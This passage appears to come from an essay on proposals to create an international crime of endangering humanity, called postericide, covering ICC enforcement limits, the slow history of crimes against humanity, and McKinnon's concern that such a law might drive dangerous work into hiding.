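As with ecocide, the International Criminal Court would have trouble reaching many of the people best placed to endanger humanity. Jodoin answers that countries which accepted the new crime would have to prosecute it themselves, and the court would step in only if they were unwilling or unable to. He adds that naming a crime gives campaigners a way to condemn conduct even if no one is tried for it. That may be useful, but it wouldn't stop a government that had refused to accept the crime.

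He also takes encouragement from crimes against humanity, a category the Allies created after the Second World War because existing law didn't cover Nazi atrocities against Germans. That history is less encouraging about speed because, as Batallas points out in *Holding the Line*, crimes against humanity still have no treaty of their own nearly eighty years later. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), a committee preparing for treaty negotiations was due to meet in January 2026.

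McKinnon accepts that there may be good strategic reasons not to push for a law against postericide if it would make international criminal law more fragile. American sanctions on the International Criminal Court have made this worry more pressing. She also fears that rich and powerful people might go to great lengths to hide dangerous work from prosecutors, so the law could make extinction more likely. Drafters could reduce that danger by allowing a partial defence to reckless postericide for people who promptly report what they have done.
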